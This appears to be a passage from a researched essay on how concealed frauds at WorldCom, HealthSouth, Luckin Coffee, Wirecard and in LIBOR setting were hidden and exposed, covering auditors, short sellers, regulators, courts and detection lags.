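WorldCom announced on 25 June that it had wrongly relabelled $3.852 billion of costs. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, then disclosed another $3.831 billion of overstated earnings. Beresford and colleagues eventually counted $9.25 billion of improper entries, including $7.3 billion of reductions in line costs. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, WorldCom acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion. The directors could not establish how much Ebbers knew, but a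 jury later convicted him of fraud.

WorldCom had been capitalising line costs for about 14 months by the time of the announcement, and manipulating them in some form for about three years. Many accountants knew. Some refused to make the entries and others looked for new jobs, but none took effective action to stop the practice. They saw no point in telling internal audit because it reported to Sullivan. Cooper's internal audit team did not know about the scheme, so they had to find it by reconciling the accounts. They succeeded only after getting access to records that the people they were auditing had withheld.

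### Why did Arthur Andersen miss it?

Much earlier, in October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain had told Andersen's British auditors that American managers had ordered them to release $33.6 million of reserves without any support. Andersen's American team asked WorldCom's management about it and apparently accepted the answer.

Andersen mainly tested WorldCom's procedures for controlling spending and checked the amounts themselves much less. For capital projects, it examined a small sample of authorisations and invoices. Sullivan's entries had no authorisation forms, so a sample drawn from authorised projects could not include them. In June 2001 Andersen's staff met to discuss how WorldCom's managers might commit fraud. They listed wrongly capitalised costs as a significant risk, but judged them unlikely and left the audit plan unchanged.

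The auditors also looked for unusual changes from one quarter to the next, which the false entries were meant to prevent. WorldCom's ratio stayed at 42% while its competitors struggled with falling prices, and that steadiness should have worried Andersen.

Managers repeatedly refused to let Andersen search the computerised ledger. Andersen accepted the refusals and apparently never told the board's audit committee. Staff also altered a revenue report before giving it to Andersen. The original listed $299 million of head-office revenue for the third quarter of 2001, much of it in large, late entries. Staff moved $211 million of this to the sales regions, where the separate items no longer appeared.

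Andersen's staff refused to speak to the directors, and the firm showed them only some of its files, so the auditors may have made checks that the directors did not know about.

### HealthSouth and the review threshold

WorldCom's false entries were so large that almost any auditor with access to the ledger should have noticed them. HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran more than 1,800 clinics and other medical facilities, kept its false entries small. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* describes quarterly "family meetings", as participants called them, where senior accountants decided how to raise earnings to the level Wall Street expected.

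Each increase in earnings needed a matching entry elsewhere in the accounts. From 1999 at the latest, the accountants added fictitious equipment to the books of individual facilities under the name "AP Summary". They knew the outside auditors, Ernst & Young, questioned additions at a facility only above a certain amount, so they stayed below it. They also varied the amounts, because identical increases everywhere would have looked suspicious. By September 2002 the false assets came to about $800 million, an average of roughly $440,000 per facility.

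A review threshold saves auditors from checking thousands of trivial purchases, but a dishonest company that knows the threshold can keep its false entries below it. HealthSouth's accountants could plan around the threshold much as Volkswagen's engineers planned around the published emissions test. If auditors check only additions above $1 million, a company with 1,800 sites could add $400,000 of imaginary equipment at each, for a total of $720 million, without triggering a check.

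Random checks are harder to plan around. If a tenth of all additions are false and auditors pick 30 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false addition is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But they still have to recognise that it is false. During the audit for 2000, HealthSouth's auditors questioned a fictitious addition at one facility. The company's accountants altered a real invoice for equipment at another facility and gave it to them. The auditors could have exposed the lie by visiting the facility or asking the supplier.

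HealthSouth's internal auditors could not examine the corporate books. Diana Henze, a vice president of finance, noticed earnings jumping late in the reporting process and filed a formal complaint in late 1999. The compliance director found large entries where Henze had told her to look, but had no access to the supporting documents. Her supervisor told her the matter was resolved. Both women described this in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Cites Warnings on HealthSouth* reports that the committee also had a memo indicating that someone had warned Ernst & Young around 1998.

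The scheme became public in March 2003. The subcommittee's chairman said a new rule requiring senior officers to certify the accounts personally had reportedly led at least one finance chief to go to the Justice Department instead. The SEC first estimated the overstatement at $1.4 billion, a figure that grew to $2.7 billion, according to Accounting Today's *HealthSouth to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC*. All five of the company's finance chiefs pleaded guilty to federal charges. They said the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had directed the fraud, but he denied it and a jury acquitted him.

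### Checks that ignore the label

WorldCom's payments were real, and Sullivan's entries moved them from one account to another. This did not change how much cash left the company, so an investor who subtracted all spending, whatever its label, from revenue would have got the same answer without the entries. HealthSouth had invented equipment, and Wirecard and Luckin Coffee had invented cash and revenue, so an inspector could look for these and find nothing.

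That total alone cannot reveal fraud, because a company that is really building a network also spends a lot of cash. Someone has to compare the label with a separate count of what the money bought. For the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported capital spending of $2.235 billion, but only $1.691 billion of that was capital spending. The other $544 million was line costs. Relabelled computing work would leave a similar mismatch if someone had separately measured what the chips did.

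Some of the hidden costs also appeared on WorldCom's tax return for 2000. Companies want to report high profits to investors but prefer to report low ones to the tax authorities, and WorldCom deducted $688 million of line costs that it had left out of the costs it reported to investors. It had to list the difference on a separate schedule, but Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen asked about it.

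Some suppliers may have noticed the mismatch as well. Sales representatives from Nortel, which sold network equipment, complained to WorldCom managers that they weren't getting their fair share of its capital spending.

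## Who exposed Wirecard and Luckin Coffee, and why not the auditors?

Nortel's sales staff noticed that WorldCom's spending looked odd, but they had little to gain from finding out why. Short sellers have more to gain, because they make money when a company's shares fall. Short sellers, journalists and a company lawyer raised the alarm about Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, and Wirecard, a German card-payment processor, both of which had faked much of their business.

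### How a short seller makes money

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at €100 each. If the price drops to €30, the investor can buy them back for €30,000 and keep €70,000, minus the fee for borrowing. If the price rises to €250, the investor loses €150,000. A short seller's losses have no upper limit, whereas someone who simply buys shares can't lose more than they paid.

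Most people involved with a company, including its managers, bankers and shareholders, want the share price to rise. Short sellers profit when it falls, so they are among the few who will pay for an investigation that might lower it. Some publish their findings to make the price fall sooner.

An investor who bet against Wirecard in 2015 would have been right about the company but could still have run out of money long before it collapsed. Its shares rose more than fourfold between the Financial Times' first sceptical articles that year and September 2018.

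### Counting customers

Luckin opened its first shops in January 2018, sold shares in New York in May 2019 and reported 4,507 shops by the end of that year. On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short-selling firm, published an anonymous 89-page report that accused Luckin of fraud. Muddy Waters tweeted that it considered the work "credible" and was betting against the shares (quoted in The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling*, 2020). The shares fell 11% that day.

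The report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), describes how 1,510 people, most of them part-time, watched 620 shops in 38 cities. They filmed from opening to closing and discarded any day with more than ten minutes of missing footage. Luckin's staff asked some of the observers to leave, and some equipment failed, so only 54% of the attempted days were usable. That left 981 full days and 11,260 hours of video.

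The average was 251.2 orders on a weekday and 199.4 on a weekend day. Some shops closed at weekends, so the average shop opened on 1.79 weekend days a week:

(251.2 × 5 + 199.4 × 1.79) ÷ 7 ≈ 230 orders a day

Customers' receipts suggested an average of 1.14 items per order, which gives about 263 items a day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, and its revenue forecast for the fourth quarter implied between 483 and 506. The report concluded that Luckin had overstated its sales volume by at least 69% in the third quarter and 88% in the fourth.

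The 69% figure is the weaker of the two because it compares Luckin's sales for July to September with video from October to December. It is right only if the shops were no busier in the earlier quarter.

Chance could not explain the gap of 181 items. If daily orders differed between shops with a standard deviation of 200, random variation would move the estimate by perhaps 20 items either way. A biased choice of shops was a bigger risk, but the sample had nearly the same mix of cities and locations as the whole chain. However, 77% of the sampled shops had opened by May 2019, compared with 59% of the chain. If older shops had more regular customers, this would have made the estimate too high, in Luckin's favour.

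Counting people avoided relying on numbers that Luckin produced. It would have been cheaper to buy the first and last coffee of the day and subtract the order numbers on the two receipts, but Luckin's software printed those numbers, and a dishonest company could make it skip some.

The investigators also collected 25,843 receipts to find out what customers really paid. These pointed to about 10 yuan an item, while Luckin reported 11.2. With an average of 4,094 shops open over a quarter of about 90 days, the true sales come out as:

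263 items × 10 yuan × 4,094 shops × 90 days ≈ 970 million yuan

Luckin had forecast revenue of 2.1 to 2.2 billion yuan, so roughly 1.1 to 1.2 billion of that would have been false. In July 2020 Luckin announced that its internal investigation had found 1.17 billion yuan of invented revenue in that quarter. The match was probably this close partly by luck, but the method clearly worked.

### Luckin's denial and admission

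Luckin at first rejected the accusations and said it "firmly stands by its business model" (TechNode, *Luckin shares dip further despite refuting fraud claims*, 2020). *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* (Ding, 2020) reports that another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company, so investors in February 2020 had conflicting assessments from two short sellers.

Luckin could have quickly shown whether its reported orders were real. Each shop had eight security cameras, and the anonymous report suggested that investors or auditors compare randomly chosen recordings with the reported orders.

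On 2 April 2020 Luckin disclosed that its chief operating officer and other employees had fabricated sales. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020), they fabricated more than $300 million in sales from at least April 2019 to January 2020. Luckin raised more than $864 million from investors during that period. The false sales went through related parties (people or firms with ties to Luckin) in three purchasing schemes. Business Recorder reports that the SEC's complaint also described a fake operations database and altered bank records, which hid the scheme from Luckin's own finance department.

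The anonymous report placed the start of the fraud in July 2019, about three months after it actually began. Its video could show that the customers were missing, but could not identify who had pretended to buy the coffee.

Luckin's auditor did find the fraud. EY, which had audited HealthSouth as Ernst & Young, said its staff had discovered invented transactions while auditing the 2019 accounts and had told the board's audit committee. Annual audits happen after the year ends, and Luckin's quarterly figures were unaudited, so EY had not yet approved any of the false sales. The short sellers made their accusations about two months before Luckin admitted the fraud. At Wirecard, however, EY had approved false accounts for years.

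### Money in somebody else's name

Wirecard was once worth €24 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former CEO Markus Braun appears in court for historic trial* (2022). Most of its reported profit came from three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard said the partners processed card payments for it in Asian countries and paid it a commission.

A company with such large profits should have had a lot of cash in the bank. Wirecard said the partners' commissions stayed in separate accounts as a guarantee, in case customers reversed their card payments. A trustee, who holds money on someone else's behalf, supposedly controlled these accounts. By the end of 2019 they were said to contain €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet.

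This arrangement let profits grow without any cash reaching an account in Wirecard's own name. It also gave auditors an innocent reason to deal with the trustee instead of the bank.

### The sceptics and the insider

As early as 2008, officials of a German shareholders' association criticised Wirecard's accounts, but it then emerged that they had bet against the shares. In 2015 Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began a series of articles in which he questioned how Wirecard made its money. In 2016 two short sellers, publishing as Zatarra, accused the company of money laundering. None of these critics had Wirecard's internal records.

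Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia, exposed the company. He was based in Singapore, and in 2018 a colleague told him that finance staff were forging contracts. Gill began an inquiry, and an outside law firm found evidence of forgery. But managers at headquarters took over the inquiry, and Gill left under pressure that autumn with copies of the documents. His mother contacted journalists, and the Financial Times published the first articles based on the files in January 2019.

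Gill's files mostly concerned fairly small sums in Singapore. They showed that people at Wirecard forged documents, but not that €1.9 billion was missing. In October 2019 the newspaper published other internal papers, which listed customers of the Dubai partner. Some of these customers said they had never heard of the partner.

Wirecard hired another audit firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the partners' business existed, because it had not received the records it needed. Iraq had been in a similar position in 2003, but it could not produce weapons it had already destroyed, whereas a company that has €1.9 billion can prove it by moving some of the money.

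### One question to the bank

Direct confirmation is a standard check on cash. The auditor looks up the bank's address independently, asks the bank what it holds for the client, and receives the answer directly from the bank. If the client supplies the bank's letter instead, the letter could be forged, so the auditor has not verified the cash. The case of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had already shown the danger in 2003, when Bank of America declared that a document confirming a €3.95 billion account was a forgery.

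The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. If EY had asked the bank directly in any of those years, the bank would probably have said it held no such money. Wirecard would then have had to explain the gap or falsely claim that another bank held the money.

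In late 2019 the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked those banks in June 2020, they said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forgeries. The Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Four days later it admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. DW reports that prosecutors say the accounts were false from 2015, so detection took about five years.

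Direct confirmation can also fail. Junior employees at the two Philippine banks appear to have helped produce some of the false papers, so an auditor who had contacted only their branches might have received a false answer. A bank's reply also covers the balance on a single day, and a company can borrow money overnight, although borrowing €1.9 billion is much harder than forging a letter.

EY, Wirecard's auditor, argued that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even thorough audits may miss collusion. That description is fair, but it does less to excuse the audit, because the forged documents could deceive only people who relied on them, and EY could have checked with an independent source. Wirecard also chose and paid EY, which gave EY a reason to avoid a dispute.

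### Why the regulator pursued the critics

After the articles in early 2019, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against the people who doubted Wirecard. On 18 February it banned new bets against the shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, a colleague and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation.

BaFin had noticed that critical articles appeared, the shares fell and short sellers profited. Both a conspiracy to spread lies and honest reporting about a fraud would produce that pattern. The 2008 episode may have made conspiracy seem the more natural explanation, and Wirecard encouraged that view by telling prosecutors that journalists were trying to extort money. Fabio De Masi, a German politician who investigated the affair, called the official response "scandalous" and said that the ban rested on a "wild conspiracy theory" about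 blackmail by Bloomberg, according to DW's *Wirecard fraud trial begins in Germany*.

Investors could also reasonably assume from the ban that BaFin had checked Wirecard's accounts before protecting its share price. But BaFin treated Wirecard as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary. It left the group's accounts to a small private watchdog, which had made little progress by the time Wirecard collapsed. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020. The heads of BaFin and the accounting watchdog lost their jobs over the affair.

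### The courts

Wirecard's former chief executive Markus Braun and two other former managers went on trial in Munich in December 2022. By April 2026 the judges had questioned more than 220 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). Jan Marsalek, the company's second-in-command, fled to Russia shortly before the collapse and has not stood trial.

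Everyone in court accepts that there was a huge fraud, but they dispute who committed it. Braun says the partners' business was real and that Marsalek's circle stole the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign of the business or the theft, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary and is also on trial, has confirmed the main charges. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings.

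In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest firms. Investors want compensation from EY because it still has money and Wirecard does not. But in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice kept EY out of the investors' collective case, Knauth (2026) reports in *Wirecard-Skandal*. That case covers misleading information to the market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY for failing in its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to resume suspended lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

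### Can anyone trust a short seller?

BaFin was wrong about Wirecard, but some short sellers do commit the abuse it suspected. A short seller can publish a frightening story and buy the shares back before anyone has checked it, so a false report can be as profitable as a true one. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on American companies from 2010 to 2017. The shares tended to fall and then recover sharply, and he concluded that the attackers' manipulative trading was the likely cause.

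Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts. Bets against these companies rose steadily for 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. This suggests short sellers are good at spotting real fraud. But the study began with proven cases and measured trading, so it can't show what share of published accusations are true.

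That share is hard to measure because a true accusation can look false for years. In mid-2019, for example, auditors had approved Wirecard's accounts and its accusers faced a criminal complaint. Stock prices are an imperfect guide too, since they can recover because investors believe a false denial.

A reader can instead judge an accusation by how much of it others could test. Muddy Waters stood to profit from the Luckin report, and the report's writers were anonymous, but anyone with a few cameras could have repeated the count at a sample of shops. Outsiders have no such way to check a claim that rests on an unnamed source inside the company, even if it is true.

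## Why did LIBOR's self-reported rates go unchecked?

Most of the loans behind the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) never took place, so outsiders couldn't count them the way anyone with a camera could count customers at a Luckin shop. LIBOR was once the world's most widely used benchmark, a published interest rate that contracts refer to. For example, a company might agree to pay LIBOR plus 2% on a loan, so its payments rose and fell with the rate. Contracts worth well over $300 trillion used LIBOR in 2012, according to the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Leggatt in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

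### Sixteen estimates a day

Every working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they could borrow from other banks in London just before 11 a.m., with a separate rate for each length of loan from overnight to a year. The panel had 16 banks for major currencies such as the dollar. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, ran the process.

These figures were estimates. A bank usually had no new three-month dollar loan to report, so the employee who submitted its figure had to judge what such a loan would have cost. Submitters used recent borrowing, prices in related markets and information from brokers, and two honest submitters could reach different answers. When a bank had taken out no three-month loan that morning, there was no true figure for an inspector to check its submission against.

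To calculate LIBOR, the BBA's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. Suppose the 16 submissions, in per cent, are:

| Position | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Lowest four | 5.18, 5.19, 5.20, 5.22 |
| Middle eight | 5.23, 5.24, 5.25, 5.26, 5.27, 5.28, 5.29, 5.30 |
| Highest four | 5.31, 5.32, 5.33, 5.34 |

The bank at 5.30% now submits 5.10% instead. Its new figure is among the lowest four, so it doesn't count, but it pushes 5.22% into the middle eight in place of 5.30%. The average falls by:

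(5.30 − 5.22) ÷ 8 = 0.01 percentage points

Bankers call this one basis point. On a three-month position of $10 billion it is worth:

$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000

Discarding extreme figures limited the damage, since submitting 1% would have had no more effect than submitting 5.10%. But if the bank at 5.29% had also switched to 5.10%, LIBOR would have fallen by just over two basis points in total. In *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates*, Braml (2016) simulated the process and found that even one bank could strongly influence the rate.

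### Two reasons to misreport

Some banks changed their figures to make money on derivatives, contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. In a simple interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR, so a trader who receives LIBOR gains when it rises.

In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's submitter in London to ask for a higher one-month rate. His traders were due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to enter 4.29% but entered 4.295%. The other seven figures in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose to 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, Deutsche Bank gained only about $7,800 from the difference, at the expense of the banks on the other side of the trades.

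The other motive was to look sound during the financial crisis. A bank that reported high borrowing costs might seem to be in trouble, so some banks deliberately understated theirs, a practice known as lowballing. The BBA published each bank's figure immediately to encourage honesty, but the IMF (2012) suggests that this rule may have backfired by making banks afraid to stand out.

Outsiders could spot lowballing more easily than manipulation by traders because lowballing kept pushing LIBOR down for months. Traders might want a higher rate one day and a lower one the next, depending on their positions, which outsiders could not see.

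### What the statistics could show

In April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that bankers doubted LIBOR, and the BBA accelerated a review of it. The dollar rate then made its largest jump since the credit crisis began. Mollenkamp (2008), in *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too*, took this as a sign that banks could be responding to the scrutiny, although a single day's jump might have had other causes.

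On 29 May the newspaper published a comparison of LIBOR with the price of default insurance, which pays out if a borrower fails to repay. The two usually moved together, but from late January 2008 insurance costs rose and LIBOR didn't keep up, according to an extract in *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (2008). CJR, a journalism review, highlighted WestLB, a German bank that reported the same borrowing costs as Credit Suisse, although insurance prices implied that WestLB was twice as likely to default.

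The discrepancy looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation, because default insurance often covers five years, while the longest LIBOR loan lasted one. Lenders might reasonably have expected WestLB to survive the next three months and still have worried about the next five years. In a panic, the price of insurance can also rise because few firms are willing to sell it. The newspaper acknowledged that its analysis did not prove banks were lying.

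Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had compared LIBOR with similar surveys that March and found that dollar LIBOR had risen substantially less than the others. *Doubts on LIBOR* quotes their finding that the average gap between LIBOR and its Singapore equivalent had widened from about zero to 2 basis points. A gap that small could come from differences in the panels or their reporting times. But it was worth $500,000 on the $10 billion position above, and if banks were lowballing in both surveys, the comparison would understate the problem.

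Whether LIBOR looked too low also depended on which rate an analyst compared it with. In early 2008 it was lower than the rate on dollar deposits at banks outside the United States, which suggested that banks were understating their borrowing costs. Yet the IMF found that LIBOR stayed very close to another measure of bank borrowing costs, from the broker ICAP, until the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. LIBOR then fell well below both rates.

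Academics examined individual banks' figures as well as the average. *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* (Snider and Youle, 2010) presented two types of evidence that LIBOR did not accurately reflect what banks paid to borrow. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012), first circulated in August 2008, compared LIBOR with other short-term rates and examined the banks' separate submissions, using screens (tests for statistical anomalies). A later paper by two of the same researchers, *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, reported that the screens had identified several unexpected patterns.

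A statistical screen can show that figures are odd without showing why. Banks may submit nearly identical figures because they have colluded, are each afraid to stand out, or face the same borrowing costs. In normal times, an analyst could have tested these explanations against actual loans. But the crisis made loans between banks scarce, so honest estimates became less reliable just as banks had more reason to lie. Estimates of the hidden tuna catch also depended on assumptions, but there had been actual sales to estimate.

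*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examines submissions from 2001 to 2012 and finds evidence of both motives for manipulation. The evidence is stronger for the banks that regulators later punished, a difference that market turmoil alone would not easily explain.

### What the messages proved

On 27 June 2012 Barclays became the first bank to settle with regulators. It paid $450 million in all, according to a case study by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill. Of this, $200 million went to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) says the fine would have been £85 million without a discount for settling early.

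Regulators obtained messages in which employees openly discussed what they were doing. In one exchange, a trader asked for three-month LIBOR to be as high as possible. The submitter offered 5.37%, and the trader replied that 5.36% would be fine. Mortgage Solutions (2012) reports that the FSA counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' dollar submitters between January 2005 and May 2009, including 11 that originated with traders outside the bank. It also counted at least 58 requests about EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro.

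The messages also exposed lowballing. Wall Street On Parade's *Need a Little Help Rigging the Market?* quotes one employee who objected to an instruction to bring his figures into line with other banks' and warned that he "will not be posting honest prices". The CFTC (2012) found that senior managers had directed the false reports to protect the bank's reputation. Statistics could not have revealed who gave the order, or that the submitter knew his figure was false.

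If the scheme began with the first requests the FSA counted, public proof took about seven and a half years.

### Why did early warnings lead to so little?

Regulators' concerns dated back to 2007, according to Hou and Skeie, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Mollenkamp (2008) reported in *Libor is in the spotlight* that Federal Reserve officials were contacting traders in London about LIBOR by May 2008. On 20 May, New York Fed analysts Cheun and Raskin (2008) described doubts in the market about whether banks could borrow at the rates they submitted, in *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility*.

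Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, sent a memo recommending LIBOR reforms to Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England. According to an archived 2012 version of Wikipedia's *Libor scandal*, the documents released by then contained no evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendations or that the Fed had followed up. In October 2008, months after the memo, a Barclays employee told a New York Fed official that LIBOR was still "absolute rubbish".

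LIBOR went unchecked partly because it belonged to a trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), whose members included the banks it needed to question. The Fed cared about the dollar rate, but the BBA set it in London. Britain's Parliament did not create a specific offence of making false statements to set a benchmark until 2012.

Officials were also trying to stop a banking panic, and they may have been reluctant to press the issue because forcing weak banks to report higher borrowing costs could have made the panic worse. It is hard to know how much this mattered. The doubts in 2008 were mainly about whether banks were understating their costs, so officials had little reason to look for messages from derivatives traders.

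By 2012 politicians and journalists were asking whether officials had condoned or even encouraged the manipulation. The Levy Economics Institute (2012) complained that this debate virtually ignored the banks' own abuses. Officials' failure to act helps explain why Barclays' submitters were still receiving traders' requests in 2009, though it doesn't excuse the banks.

### Can an estimate be a lie?

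British prosecutors charged 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Juries acquitted 11 and convicted seven, and two pleaded guilty. Tom Hayes, who had traded derivatives linked to yen LIBOR at UBS and Citigroup in Tokyo, was the first to stand trial. He received 14 years in prison in 2015, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR.

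Hayes admitted asking for figures that would help his trades, but said he had only wanted submitters to choose the most helpful figure from a range of reasonable ones. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure was not a genuine estimate if the submitter took any account of commercial advantage. That prevented the jury from considering Hayes's defence.

In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions. Leggatt reasoned that a submission was a statement of opinion, so it was false if the submitter did not hold that opinion. A trader's influence might be good evidence of this, but the jury had to decide.

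An American appeals court had gone further in 2022, when it overturned the convictions of Connolly and a colleague. It held that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever its motive for submitting it. Leggatt pointed out that under this test an inflated figure could never be false, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend at more than the market rate.

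Suppose a submitter thinks the bank could borrow at somewhere between 2.50% and 2.53%, and enters 2.53% because a trader wants a high figure. The three approaches give different answers:

| Approach | If the submitter thought 2.51% was the best estimate | If the submitter thought 2.53% was as good as any other |
|---|---|---|
| Judge at Hayes's trial | False | False |
| American appeals court | Not false | Not false |
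| UK Supreme Court | False | For the jury to decide |

In the Supreme Court's judgment, Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted either Hayes or Palombo. He also accepted that LIBOR's definition did not allow banks to consider their own commercial advantage, but a figure that broke this rule was not automatically fraudulent.

The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted the cases, decided not to seek retrials. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders. ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that prosecutors did not oppose their appeals. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) says that nothing distinguished these cases from the first two.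 Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026) reports that he argued he had done so on the wrong legal basis. That left one of the nine convictions standing.

### From estimates to transactions

LIBOR was phased out in 2023, according to the financial publication IFR. Its main dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. The main sterling replacement, SONIA, is based on overnight loans without such backing. Every loan has a lender and a borrower, so there is a third-party record to check.

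Real trades can still distort a rate, but they cost money. Say firms lend $100 billion overnight at 5.00%, and the benchmark is the average weighted by the size of each loan. To raise it by one basis point, a trader could borrow another $10 billion at 5.11%:

(100 × 5.00 + 10 × 5.11) ÷ 110 = 5.01

The trader would pay about $31,000 a night in extra interest. A three-month payment now depends on the overnight rate throughout the period, so the trader would have to do this for about 90 nights, at a cost of about $2.75 million, to earn $250,000 on a $10 billion position. Manipulation could still be profitable on a $200 billion position, or if the lender secretly returned the extra interest.

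The new rates also measure something different from LIBOR. SOFR reflects the cost of borrowing overnight against safe collateral, while three-month LIBOR was meant to reflect what a bank would pay to borrow for three months without collateral. In a crisis, a bank's borrowing costs can rise while SOFR stays flat or falls, so a bank that lent at SOFR plus 2% may lose money on the loan.

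## Which channels uncover concealment, and how fast?

In the LIBOR case, statistics gave outsiders grounds for suspicion in 2008, but regulators needed the banks' internal messages to prove that employees had misreported rates. Other concealments also came to light in stages, often through a different channel at each stage.

| Case | Start of concealment | First outside signal | Public proof | Official admission | First channel | What supplied the proof |
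|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | 1962 | 1993 | 1993, by a presidential adviser | Third-party record | Insiders |
| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | 1958 | 1979 | 1989 | Accident | Physical trace |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1979 | 1992 | 1992 | Accident | Insiders |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | December 1990 or May 1991 | June 1991 | July 1991 | Physical trace or insider | Inspectors' photographs |
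| Southern bluefin tuna | About 1990 | Late 1990s | 2006 | 2006, in part | Third-party record | Third-party record |
| WorldCom | 1999 | 2000 | 2002 | 2002 | Insiders | Balance check |
| HealthSouth | 1999 or earlier | 1999 | 2003 | From 2003, by finance chiefs | Insider | Insiders |
| LIBOR | 2005 | 2007–2008 | 2012 | 2012, by settlement | Statistical anomaly | Internal messages |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 | Physical trace | Insider |
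| CFC-11 | About 2013 | 2016 | 2018 | 2018, in part | Physical trace | Physical trace |
| Wirecard | 2015 | 2015 | 2020 | 2020 | Outside investigators | Third-party record |
| Luckin Coffee | April 2019 | Late 2019 | January 2020 | April 2020 | Outside investigators | Outside investigators |

Some of these dates are judgements. For example, Wirecard's starting date comes from prosecutors, and CFC-11's is roughly when emissions began to rise.

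In eight of the twelve cases, the first signal and the proof came from different sources. Outside evidence showed that something was wrong with Soviet whaling, Soviet biology, LIBOR and Volkswagen's cars, but it took insiders or internal documents to show what it was. At WorldCom, the first signal came from employees, who complained to auditors in 2000, but the company admitted nothing until its internal auditors traced the false entries two years later.

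Outsiders often had the first signal years before anyone proved the case. The gap between signal and proof made up 31 of the 45 years of detection lag in the whaling case, 21 of the 22 after the Kyshtym explosion, and more than half of the lag for Soviet biological weapons, LIBOR and Wirecard. Some of the delay therefore came from failing to follow up evidence that somebody already had.

The companies and banks kept their secrets for nine months to nine years, and the Soviet and Iraqi governments for nine to 45 years. The difference is not surprising, because governments can close sites and imprison people who talk, but twelve famous cases are too few to establish a general rule.

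### Who exposes fraud at large companies?

Larger samples exist for corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each known fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, because American law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. After removing smaller companies, dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million, they had 216 cases, including WorldCom and HealthSouth. Companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting anything, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

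The team read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the events that led to exposure. This was not always the person who became famous for it. At Enron, an energy company, the team credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the whistleblower.

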